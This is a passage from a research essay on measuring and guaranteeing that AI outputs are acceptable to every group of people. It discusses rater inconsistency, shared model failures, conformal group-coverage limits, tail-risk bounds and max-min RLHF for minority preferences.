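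To measure inconsistency, researchers need the same person to rate the same thing twice. Kirk and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where this had happened, and the scores differed by 5.8 points on average, with a median of 1. In 40 cases where different people had rated an identical prompt and response, the gap between the highest and lowest score averaged 35.4 points. This suggests that most disagreement is between people rather than within them. But nearly all the repeats arose when two models gave the same answer to one prompt, so participants rated the two copies side by side. The 5.8-point difference therefore measures how precisely people can place a slider rather than whether they would give the same score a week later.

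Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report much less reassuring results. They compared similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20 percent) were inconsistent. In *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36 percent) were inconsistent. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

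The 36 percent overstates the problem, because some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven prompt pairs differed only in wording. On those, 29 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. They also sorted 44 cases of inconsistent ratings of identical PRISM content by likely cause, and attributed 25 to people having no real preference. They had selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so these results don't show how often people lack a preference.

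Such noise lowers the intraclass correlation. Suppose each judgement in the mixed case has a 10 percent chance of flipping. The overall rejection rate rises from 10 to 18 percent. The small group now seems to reject 76 percent of the outputs instead of 82, and the large group 12 percent instead of 2. The correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.25, even though the same 100 people still object to most of the outputs. A low correlation in noisy data is therefore weak evidence that rejections rotate among people.

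In PluriHarms, the people who saw more harm tended to be the more consistent raters, so inconsistency isn't a reason for developers to discard their ratings. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the most inconsistent people, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it by choosing certain kinds of people.

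### When several models fail the same cases

Researchers have more thoroughly measured a related problem, in which several AI systems make errors on the same cases. Bommasani and colleagues used their ratio of observed to expected systemic failures, described in the previous section, to test whether developers who share training data fail the same people more often.

One of their datasets contains US census records for 3.6 million people. They trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one condition all three models learned from the same people's records, and in the other each model learned from different people's. Across their datasets and types of model, sharing the records generally, though not always, increased the number of people whom every model failed. The models' error rates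 were almost identical in the two conditions, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

In the census data, the ratio for racial groups stayed near 1, the value expected from chance, while the ratio for individuals was clearly higher. An audit that compared only the average failure rates of racial groups would have found little sign of the repeated failures.

Bommasani and colleagues also tested foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, and found that sharing one had mixed effects. On photographs of celebrities, models built on the same foundation model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch. Models that shared a foundation model had more failures in common when developers adapted it lightly than when they retrained all of its parameters on the photographs.

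*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same comparison to commercial products. It tested three systems for each of three tasks: recognizing emotions in faces, spoken commands and the sentiment of texts. On all eleven datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of these datasets, with expected rates calculated by multiplying the three systems' failure rates.

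| Dataset | Failure rates of the three systems | All three fail, expected | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28, 34 and 39 percent | 3.8 percent | 15.2 percent |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22, 26 and 47 percent | 2.7 percent | 12.9 percent |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11, 15 and 18 percent | 0.3 percent | 6.5 percent |
| SHOP (text) | 8, 10 and 12 percent | 0.09 percent | 3.9 percent |

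The gap is widest where the systems are most accurate. Common failures are about four times as frequent as expected on RAFDB, and about 43 times as frequent on SHOP. All three systems fail on about one SHOP text in 26, whereas fewer than one in 1,000 would be expected from their individual failure rates alone.

The systems improved over the three years of data, but they rarely improved on the cases that all of them got wrong. When Amazon's system got better on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, both competitors already got 65 percent of its newly correct texts right. It fixed 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but it also made new errors on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of common failures didn't fall. On average across all the improvements in the study, 10 percent of the gains were on cases that the other two systems both got wrong, although such cases made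 up 27 percent of the room for improvement.

Part of the pattern occurs because some cases are harder than others. Toups and colleagues could match the data with a model in which 20 to 30 percent of cases were two to five times as likely to cause an error. In one dataset of faces, shared failures became more frequent as human annotators disagreed more about the emotion, but they also occurred on faces that nearly all annotators agreed on. Human experts show the pattern too. On images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than those of two AI models.

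Both studies offer only an analogy for acceptance. They concern errors by several models, and each row in the commercial data is a face, a recording or a text, not a person who returns day after day. Errors are also measured against a correct answer, whereas a person who rejects an answer about immigration may not be mistaken about anything. The studies show that failures can be heavily concentrated even when the average is good, and that raising the average may not reduce the concentration. They can't provide an intraclass correlation for people who reject one system's outputs.

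### When many people judge the same chatbot

DICES-350 is the dataset closest to an acceptance table. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 people in the United States, who each judged the same 350 conversations between a person and a chatbot. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into unsafe answers. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and the researchers counted a rater's verdict as unsafe if any answer was "yes".

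After quality checks, 104 raters and 36,400 verdicts remained. Just over 60 percent of the verdicts were "safe", 33 percent were "unsafe" and 6 percent were "unsure". If "unsafe" counts as rejection, acceptance was far below 90 percent, as expected for conversations chosen to be provocative. Safety verdicts are also only a rough measure of acceptance, since a person can tolerate an answer and still think it breaks a safety rule.

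Quality checks matter more here than in most studies because a standard filter for careless raters can remove the most persistent dissenters before anyone counts them. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. A rater who marks all 350 conversations "unsafe" without reading them produces the same labels as a member of the fixed bloc who sincerely rejects every output. The paper doesn't break the 19 down by label, and those who gave a single label may all have chosen "safe".

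In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) asked whether demographic groups account for the disagreement among the 104 raters. They measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. To test each result, they shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and checked how often a random group scored as high or as low as the real one.

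Agreement within groups ranged from 0.07 among Asian women to 0.24 among Latina women, so even the most cohesive groups were far from unanimous. Race or ethnicity made a significant difference on its own. Age and gender did not, though gender mattered in combination with race. White men agreed with one another 26 percent more than they agreed with everyone else on this measure, partly because they favoured "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters.

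Alpha can't detect persistent dissenters, so a value near zero doesn't rule them out. Alpha compares the disagreement between raters with the amount expected if each rater kept their own mix of answers but scattered them over the conversations at random, so it takes each person's rejection rate as given. In the small group of the mixed case, every member rejects 82 percent of the outputs, and 82 of the 100 members reject each output. Two members picked at random disagree about 30 percent of the time. They would disagree just as often if each had scattered their rejections at random, so alpha is about zero.

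The PluriHarms data give some evidence that people differ systematically. Demographic traits, psychological traits and prompt features together account for 31 percent of the variance in harm ratings. Some prompt features also affected raters differently. For example, sexual content raised harm ratings more among people who considered religion more important. These interactions were all small, and people can differ predictably in their average ratings without anyone rejecting most of what they see.

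### The missing number

A search for rater-level analyses from 2025 and 2026 found none that gives either the share of people who reject most of a system's outputs or an intraclass correlation for acceptance. Developers therefore don't know whether real populations are closer to the fixed-bloc, rotating or mixed case.

Repeated rejection can sometimes be measured with existing data. DICES-350, for example, includes an identifier for each rater, so an analyst could calculate a rejection rate for each of the 104 raters. To match the guarantee, the analyst would keep only the conversations that at least 90 percent of raters called safe, then count how often each rater disagreed with that majority. Running the analysis with and without the 19 excluded raters would show how much the result depends on the quality checks. The estimate would still be rough with so few people. If ten of the 104 were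 persistent dissenters, the 95 percent interval for a wider population of similar people would run from about 5 to 17 percent.

In D3, the larger second dataset that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, 4,309 people in 21 countries each judged about 35 social media posts. That is enough people to estimate quite well how much personal rates vary, but the posts were written by people, not an AI system. PRISM does contain AI outputs, but participants wrote their own prompts, and different people rarely rated the same response. An analyst could find people who gave low scores to everything, but couldn't tell whether others would have accepted the same answers.

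A company with a popular chatbot has far more data than any of these, since its users react to outputs every day. But users choose their own questions, most never rate an answer, and those who dislike nearly everything may stop using the product. Someone who leaves after three bad answers adds only three rejections to the data, while a satisfied user can add thousands of acceptances. The company should therefore weight each person equally when it estimates how many people reject most outputs, and follow up with the people who left.

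## Can acceptance be guaranteed for every group, and not only overall?

Without a count of persistent dissenters, a developer who wants to protect them needs a guarantee that holds however the rejections are distributed. The developer could promise at least 90 percent acceptance in every group as well as in the whole population. Statisticians have worked out when such guarantees are possible, mostly for predictions rather than acceptance.

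### Reliable overall, wrong for the young

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range, such as 10 to 15 mmHg, for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges have 95 percent marginal coverage if they contain the true result for 95 percent of patients on average. Ranges with this coverage could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4 percent of patients are that young, the doctor can reach 95 percent overall by being right about 99 percent of the others.

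Conditional coverage requires the range to be right 95 percent of the time for patients with any given combination of age, family history and symptoms. Most patients probably think they are getting this stronger guarantee.

Marginal coverage is easy to achieve. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes the standard method, which works with any prediction model. Suppose a doctor has a model and 99 past patients whose data wasn't used to build it. The doctor sorts the model's 99 errors by size, then gives the next patient a range equal to the model's prediction plus or minus the 95th smallest error. If all 100 patients are a random sample, the next patient's error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it falls within the range at least 95 percent of the time. A bad model only makes the range wider. But the guarantee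 is for a random draw from all patients, so it doesn't apply to someone the doctor already knows is 22.

A 90 percent acceptance rate has the same weakness. In the fixed-bloc case, the 100 people in the bloc correspond to the patients under 25.

### Why every tenth requires 99 percent

Raising the overall figure far enough protects every large group automatically. Barber and colleagues prove this in their Lemma 1, and the proof takes one line. Suppose at most 1 percent of people reject an output, and let $G$ be any group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Then

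$$0.01\;\ge\;P(\text{reject})\;\ge\;P(\text{reject and in }G)\;=\;P(G)\,P(\text{reject}\mid G)\;\ge\;0.1\,P(\text{reject}\mid G)$$

If 99 percent of people accept an output, then at least 90 percent accept it in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. At most 1 percent of the population reject the output, so even if they all belong to one such group, they are at most 10 percent of it. In general, to keep rejection at or below $\alpha$ in every group with a share of at least $\delta$, it is enough to keep overall rejection at or below $\alpha\delta$.

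| Smallest group to protect | Overall acceptance that ensures 90 percent in every such group |
|---|---|
| Half of the population | 95 percent |
| A tenth | 99 percent |
| A twentieth | 99.5 percent |
| A hundredth | 99.9 percent |

If "every group" means every possible group, lowering the required acceptance rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 11 of 1,000 people reject an output. Those 11 and any 89 others form a group of 100 with 89 percent acceptance. When 100 people reject an output, as in all three running examples, they make up a tenth of the population, and none of them accept it.

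Supporting 99 percent acceptance at 95 percent confidence takes a unanimous panel of 299 raters, compared with 29 for 90 percent. On a divisive question, there may be no answer that 99 percent of people accept. Even if every output reaches 99 percent, the same ten people in 1,000 could reject all of them, and the lemma's guarantee does not cover a group that small.

### The impossibility theorem

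Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction ranges, no method can protect every tenth of the population without such a high overall figure. If a method guarantees 95 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, whatever the data look like, its ranges must be roughly as wide on average as ranges with 99.5 percent coverage overall.

The word "roughly" allows a method to give most patients an even wider range and the rest an empty one, which is always wrong. In the extreme case, it would tell a random 95 percent of patients that their blood pressure could change by any amount, and give the other 5 percent an empty range. This satisfies the guarantee in every group but is useless to everyone. Earlier theorems by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that a stricter guarantee, 95 percent coverage at each exact combination of characteristics, requires ranges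 that are infinitely long on average.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of the data. A method therefore can't assume that similar patients respond similarly, and must allow for a sudden failure at some particular combination of age and symptoms.
- No exact combination of characteristics has a positive probability of recurring, so the doctor never sees two identical patients.
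- Every sufficiently large group counts, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

Dropping an assumption can make more possible. If similar patients do respond similarly, for instance, some methods approach conditional coverage as the data grow.

The theorem applies to acceptance only by analogy, because it concerns how wide a range must be to achieve a given coverage. A forecaster can always get more coverage by widening the range, but a developer has no equivalent way to make everyone accept an output. A vaguer answer may come closest, but people can reject vague answers too.

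The reason behind the theorem does apply to acceptance. Data about some people support a claim about others only if something connects the two, such as random sampling or an assumption that similar people react alike. Random sampling connects a sample to the whole population, but the sample may include nobody from a small group. A random sample of 100 people has a 37 percent chance of missing a group that makes up 1 percent of the population.

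### Groups named in advance

A developer can do much better by listing the groups before it collects any data and then testing each one separately. If 29 randomly chosen members of a group all accept an output, the Clopper-Pearson bound from the first section gives 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the group would accept it.

For 95 percent confidence in 20 groups at once, the developer can divide the permitted error among the groups, just as it would among outputs. This raises the number of people needed to 57 per group, or 1,140 in total if the groups don't overlap. Covering 100 outputs in each group brings the total to 2,000 claims, but the number of people needed per group grows slowly with the number of claims, and the same people can judge all the outputs.

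| What the developer claims with 95 percent confidence | Members needed per group if nobody rejects |
|---|---|
| 90 percent acceptance of one output in one group | 29 |
| The same in 20 groups | 57 |
| The same in 20 groups for each of 100 outputs | 101 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good system would often fail such small tests. If 95 percent of a group accept an output, a panel of 29 members has only a 23 percent chance of being unanimous. With 20 groups of 57, the chance of no rejections is about one in 100,000, even with 99 percent acceptance in every group. With larger panels of 200 members per group, the developer can allow eight rejections in each and keep the same 95 percent confidence. Twenty groups with 99 percent acceptance would then all pass more than 99 percent of the time.

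Finding a group's members can be harder than testing them. If a group makes up 1 percent of the population, a developer who recruits at random from the whole population needs about 2,900 people, on average, to find 29 members. To be 95 percent sure of finding 29, the developer needs about 3,800. Recruiting within the group is cheaper, but the participants still have to be a random sample of it, and volunteers from an advocacy organization, for example, might not be.

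Duchi (2025) derives a similar penalty for prediction sets in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*. Coverage can be achieved within chosen groups, up to an error that grows as the group shrinks. Duchi's bound on this error is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of the population, so it is ten times as large for a group of 1 percent as for the whole population.

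The groups may overlap, and there can even be infinitely many of them. Barber and colleagues give the example of groups that each contain everyone sufficiently similar to a particular patient. Their method gives each patient the widest range that any of the patient's groups needs. How narrow the ranges stay depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way. The dimension is 11 for groups defined by similarity on ten characteristics. The method works well if the dimension is much smaller than the number of data points in the smallest group. If the dimension is more than about twice the total number of data points, protecting all the groups in the collection is as hard as protecting every possible group.

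An acceptance audit can report the lowest certified rate among the groups a person belongs to in the same way, but it will miss any dissenters whom the list of groups doesn't single out. If the fixed bloc makes up a tenth of every group on the list, every group has exactly 90 percent acceptance. The census experiments in the previous section suggest that this is a real danger, since individuals' repeated failures barely showed up in the averages for racial groups.

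### Equal rates can hide unequal benefits

Even when a developer has the right groups, equal rates may not mean the groups are equally well served. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* with 600 participants, who named the occupation of a person in a photograph, the occupation described in a biography, or the emotion in a voice recording. Some worked without help, and others saw a model's list of likely answers.

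One kind of list contained the right answer about 90 percent of the time overall. Another was calibrated separately for each demographic group to reach 90 percent in all of them. The researchers compared how much each kind of list improved each group's odds of answering correctly. The table shows the largest group improvement divided by the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Lists with 90 percent coverage overall | Lists with 90 percent coverage in each group |
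|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | 1.12 | 1.33 |
| Voices | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equalizing coverage made the benefits less equal in all three tasks, probably because raising coverage for a group on which the model performs badly requires adding more answers to that group's lists, and longer lists are less helpful. In the photograph task, the largest gap between groups in average list length rose from 0.75 answers to 3.16. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing list lengths instead.

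*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human participants with language models, which made it possible to add a fourth task and compare five methods. On all four tasks, a smaller gap in coverage correlated across methods with less equal benefits, and a smaller gap in list length correlated with more equal benefits. The language models are only a rough substitute for people. Separate calibration was less fair with both, but the size of the effect often differed. On the biographies, the most-helped group gained 33 percent more than the least-helped group with human participants and 8 percent more with language models.

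Researchers still pursue coverage within groups. *Tilted Mondrian* (October 2026) keeps it as a requirement and tries to reduce finer disparities without violating it.

These experiments suggest a similar risk for acceptance, though they are not direct evidence of it. A developer could raise acceptance in a sceptical group by giving its members vaguer answers, much as the model gave some groups longer lists. Every group might then reach 90 percent acceptance while one got answers that were tolerable but not very useful. An audit of acceptance by group should therefore also check how useful each group finds the answers.

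### Dissenters whom nobody has named

A developer with several ratings from each person can protect people without knowing which groups they belong to. It can treat each person's rejection rate as a loss and limit the worst losses. Several summaries of these losses distinguish the running examples, which all have the same average loss.

| | Rotating | Mixed | Fixed bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rejection rate | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
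| 90th percentile | 10 percent | 2 percent | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 10 percent | 82 percent | 100 percent |
| Tail mean of the worst tenth | 10 percent | 82 percent | 100 percent |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The 90th percentile is the wrong choice here because it leaves out the tenth of people who do most of the rejecting, which makes the fixed-bloc case look best. The tail mean avoids this problem by averaging the rates of the worst-off tenth.

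Limiting the tail mean is another way to guarantee acceptance for every group. Snell and colleagues note that the tail mean equals the highest average loss in any subgroup of the chosen size. If the tail mean of the worst tenth is at most 10 percent, then every group that makes up a tenth of the population, named or not, accepts at least 90 percent of the outputs on average. The rotating case meets this standard with only 90 percent acceptance per output. Lemma 1 requires 99 percent because it protects every group on every output, whereas under the tail mean standard a group can reject one output if it accepts enough of the others.

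A developer can limit the tail mean by applying the quantile risk control method of Snell and colleagues to a random sample of people. Suppose for now that the developer knows each sampled person's true rejection rate.

1. Sort the rates from lowest to highest.
2. For each rate in the list, calculate a share of the population that almost certainly has a rate no higher than that. The calculation works for any population, because the share at or below the $i$-th lowest of $n$ sampled rates behaves like the $i$-th lowest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. (Ties only make the result more cautious.) The method chooses the shares so that all of them are correct together with 95 percent confidence.
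3. Assume the worst about everything in between. Anyone who might lie between two rates in the list gets the higher one, and anyone who might lie above the top of the list gets 100 percent.
4. Calculate the percentile or tail mean of this pessimistic population. The true figure is no higher, with 95 percent confidence.

A simplified version uses only the highest rejection rate in the sample. If that rate is 20 percent among 299 people, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of the population reject no more than 20 percent of outputs. The remaining 1 percent might reject everything, so the tail mean of the worst tenth is at most 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, or 28 percent. With only 29 people in the sample, a tenth of the population might reject everything, and the limit on the tail mean would be 100 percent.

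Using the whole list gives better limits, but they are still loose. In one test, Snell and colleagues applied the method to a model that detects objects in photographs. The best version guaranteed a tail mean of at most 0.419 for the worst tenth of cases, and the actual figure was 0.207. An older technique could guarantee only a limit of 1.0, the highest possible value.

The method can also choose between versions of a system, using a stricter confidence level to account for the number of versions. Choosing the version with the lowest guaranteed tail mean, rather than the lowest guaranteed average, reduced the guaranteed tail mean from 0.472 to 0.453. It also raised the guaranteed average loss from 0.088 to 0.107, so protecting the worst-off cases meant accepting a weaker guarantee on the average. The next section covers the same trade-off in training a system for the people it serves worst.

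Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, make the limits much tighter. They sort the known losses and use them as dividing lines, so that 99 losses split the range of possible losses into 100 intervals. They then count how many losses from a new batch fall into each interval, and prove that every possible set of counts is equally likely. Moving each new loss to the top of its interval gives the worst case for each set of counts, and they report a limit that holds for, say, 90 percent of these sets.

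The tests used 200 known cases, 500 new ones and a maximum permitted risk of 0.4. On a set of photographs, earlier methods were so cautious that the actual risk differed from the limit by 0.309 on average. The new method reduced that gap to 0.066 and still kept the risk within the limit in 90 percent of trials, as guaranteed. A rival method that relies on large samples did so in only about 84 percent of trials when limiting the tail mean. For acceptance, the guarantee would cover the next 500 users rather than the whole population, and only if they come from the same population as the first 200, so a product that becomes popular in a new country would need a new test.

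### Limits on inequality

The Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality, runs from 0 when everyone has the same loss towards 1 when one person has all of it. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2023), in *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications*, extend quantile risk control to measures like this. The Gini coefficient divides a weighted sum of losses by their average, so an upper limit on it needs an upper limit for the numerator and a lower limit for the denominator. Deng and colleagues get both from the same sorted sample. In a formula, with $U(p)$ and $L(p)$ as the upper and lower limits on the loss at percentile $p$,

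$$\text{Gini}\;\le\;\frac{\int_0^1 2p\,U(p)\,dp}{\int_0^1 L(p)\,dp}-1$$

The method needs no demographic data. Deng and colleagues used a related measure, the Atkinson index, to compare two versions of a film recommendation system. The version with the lower guaranteed index spread losses more evenly across users, and within age and gender groups that the method had no information about. They acknowledge that the limits can be loose when data are scarce and hold only if new users resemble the sample.

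A more basic drawback of using the Gini coefficient for persistent rejection is that it measures inequality rather than harm. If everyone rejects everything, it is 0. If the 900 people in the mixed case start accepting every output and the other 100 don't change, it rises from 0.72 to 0.90, although nobody is worse off. In another experiment, Deng and colleagues avoid relying on it alone by adding a fifth of the Gini coefficient to the average loss. A developer whose main concern is people who reject most outputs would do better to limit the tail mean.

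### When each person rates only a few outputs

So far we have assumed that the developer knows each person's true rejection rate. In practice it has only a short record of each person's judgments, so some people look like dissenters by chance, which distorts these measures too. Suppose everyone judges ten outputs and has the same independent 10 percent chance of rejecting each one. The tail mean of the worst tenth then appears to be 28 percent instead of 10 percent, and the Gini coefficient appears to be 0.50 instead of 0.

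For these two measures, the error is at least on the cautious side. If each person judges a random selection of outputs, chance spreads out the observed rejection rates without changing their average, so the population looks more unequal than it is. A limit on the tail mean calculated from the observed rates is therefore still valid, but more cautious. Percentiles are less reliable. If each person judged five outputs, 59 percent of the people in this example would reject none, and the median rate would appear to be 0 instead of 10 percent.

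Psychologists faced the same problem with short tests. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces it to Lord's work in the 1960s, which modeled each person as having an unknown chance of answering a question correctly. A few answers aren't enough to estimate one person's chance accurately, but with enough people it may be possible to estimate how those chances are distributed across the population.

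If each person gives $t$ yes-or-no answers, the distribution of observed rates can differ from the true distribution by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) presents a method that reduces this error to an amount proportional to $1/t$, the best that any method can achieve, provided there are enough people. Going from 25 to 100 ratings per person would halve the first error but cut the second to a quarter. The method's guarantee is about the accuracy of an estimate, though, and doesn't by itself give a limit that holds with 95 percent confidence.

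A developer can get such a limit from two ratings per person by counting the people who reject both times. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses repeated measurements to strengthen guarantees for prediction sets. It limits the average of the squared error rates rather than the average of the rates, which gives more weight to cases with high error rates. This makes the prediction sets wider when the underlying model is poor, but only very slightly wider when it is accurate.

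The average squared rejection rate, $q$, is the chance that a random person rejects both of two randomly drawn outputs. Someone who rejects at least half of all outputs has a squared rate of at least 0.25, so the share of such people can't exceed $q/0.25$, or $4q$.

Suppose 1,000 randomly chosen people each judge two outputs, drawn at random for each person. If at most 12 of them reject both, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that $q$, the probability of a double rejection, is below 2 percent. Fewer than 8 percent of the population would then reject half or more of the outputs. With the per-output guarantee alone, that share could be as high as 20 percent. If rejections are independent, the system would pass this test about four times in five. The mixed and fixed-bloc cases would almost certainly fail because they produce far more double rejections.

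## How can a system be trained for the people it serves worst?

The tests in the previous section can reveal that a system fails some people, but to improve it, the developer has to change the training. The standard way to train a chatbot on people's preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model that scores answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers without drifting too far from its original behaviour.

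Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility of a "mythical" user, whose preferences best explain the pooled comparisons but might not match any real person's.

### How averaging favours the majority

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

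$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose 900 people choose a detailed answer over a short one 80 percent of the time, and 100 others choose the short one 80 percent of the time. In the pooled data, the detailed answer wins 74 percent of the comparisons. A single reward model therefore scores the detailed answer 1.05 points higher, and the chatbot learns to write detailed answers for everybody. Without the minority's choices, the gap would have been 1.39 points, so including them weakened the model's estimate of the majority's preference without getting the minority short answers.

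Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model must leave some groups worse off than a model trained only for them. They call this an impossibility result. If a group makes up a share $\eta$ of the population, the reward it loses is at least

$$C\,\epsilon\,(1-\eta)$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are, and $C$ depends on technical settings such as the penalty for drifting from the original model. The bound gets larger as the group shrinks, but not by much once the group is small. The last factor is 0.9 for a tenth of the population and 0.99 for a hundredth, so the distinctiveness of the group matters more.

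The theorem compares each group's reward with what it would get from a model tailored to that group. If the groups want different things, no single model can match all the tailored ones, whatever the training method. A different method can only change which groups get less reward, and how much less.

Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a single reward model predicts the choices of two groups with different preferences, using GPT-4 to simulate the groups.

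| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| 2 to 1 | 73 percent | 49 percent |
| 6 to 1 | 72 percent | 45 percent |
| 10 to 1 | 72 percent | 42 percent |

When the majority outnumbered the minority two to one, the reward model did no better for the minority than guessing, which would be right half of the time. At ten to one, it was wrong more often than right. Training a chatbot on that model would push it away from what the minority wants.

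### Raising the lowest group

The remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed is max-min training. The developer fits a separate reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$, then looks for the chatbot $\pi$ whose lowest group reward is as high as possible:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(\text{answers from }\pi)\,]$$

The developer alternates between finding the group with the lowest average reward and updating the chatbot to raise that group's reward. When another group has the lowest average, training switches to that one. A group's size does not affect the objective.

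In a small test with the model GPT-2, 80 percent of the simulated users wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and 20 percent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. In a larger test with the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2, GPT-4 judged answers to 50 questions by each group's preferences. After ordinary RLHF on data with a ten-to-one majority, the trained model's answers beat the original model's in 55 percent of cases by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. After max-min training, the figures were 57.5 and 60 percent. Differences of a few points mean little with 50 questions, but the minority's figure was 15 points higher with max-min training than with ordinary RLHF.

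The majority lost nothing in these tests. In the first test, one review could satisfy both groups because a review can be both positive and short. Suppose instead that a prompt has only two answers, and that 900 people accept only A while 100 accept only B. Always giving A satisfies 90 percent of people. If everyone must get the same random mixture of answers, max-min training gives each answer half the time. This raises the minority's acceptance from 0 to 50 percent, but lowers the majority's from 100 to 50 percent and overall acceptance from 90 to 50 percent.

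Max-min training also requires the developer to compare rewards between groups, which the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score in one group changes none of its predictions but can change which group appears worst off. Acceptance rates have a fixed zero, so a developer can compare them between groups and try to raise worst-group acceptance, the acceptance rate of the group where it is lowest.

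### When the minority has little data

The max-min objective ignores group size, but the developer still has to learn a small group's preferences from the comparisons it supplies, which are usually few. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that max-min training serves a minority worse as its data become sparse. They repeated the film review experiment with different minority shares and changed the preferences so that the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones. In a second experiment, on school mathematics problems, the majority mainly wanted brief solutions, the minority mainly wanted detailed step-by-step ones, and both cared somewhat about correctness.

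Their alternative trains part of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and adds a small separate part for each group. The shared part can learn what the groups have in common, such as a liking for correct solutions. The error in a separately trained reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons the group supplied, whereas the bound on the shared version's error shrinks with the square root of the number in the whole dataset. If a group supplied 100 of 10,000 comparisons, that square root would be 10 without sharing and 100 with it. The table gives the average score of the chatbot's answers by the minority's standards.

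| Minority share | Film reviews, max-min | Film reviews, shared | Mathematics, max-min | Mathematics, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5 percent | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10 percent | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15 percent | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20 percent | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With perfect knowledge of both groups' preferences, max-min training would have scored 0.808 on the reviews and 0.415 on the mathematics. Most of the shortfall when the minority's share is 1 percent therefore comes from not knowing what the minority wants.

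Sharing part of the reward model between groups helped in every film review test, and in mathematics when the minority was at most 10 percent. Separate reward models did better in mathematics once the minority reached 15 percent, perhaps because the minority then supplied enough data and the shared part got in the way. Mukherjee and colleagues also built a common preference into both groups, which somewhat favours sharing. A minority that rejects what everyone else accepts may have much less in common with the majority.

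If a developer can identify the minority, a simpler option is to recruit more of its members as raters. Overrepresenting them doesn't distort the max-min objective, because that objective doesn't weight groups by size.

### Comparing each group with its own best option

Max-min training gives no weight to a group's gains while another group is worse off. Suppose no mixture of answers can give group X an average value above 0.3, while group Y could get 0.9. The lowest group has 0.3 whether Y gets 0.9 or 0.35, so both outcomes score the same under the objective.

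Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group with what the developer could have achieved for that group. They call a random mixture of answers a lottery. A group's benchmark is the single lottery that would give its members the highest average value if the developer knew exactly how much they valued every answer. The group's distortion is

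$$\text{distortion}=\frac{\text{average value of the group's best lottery}}{\text{average value of what the group receives}}$$

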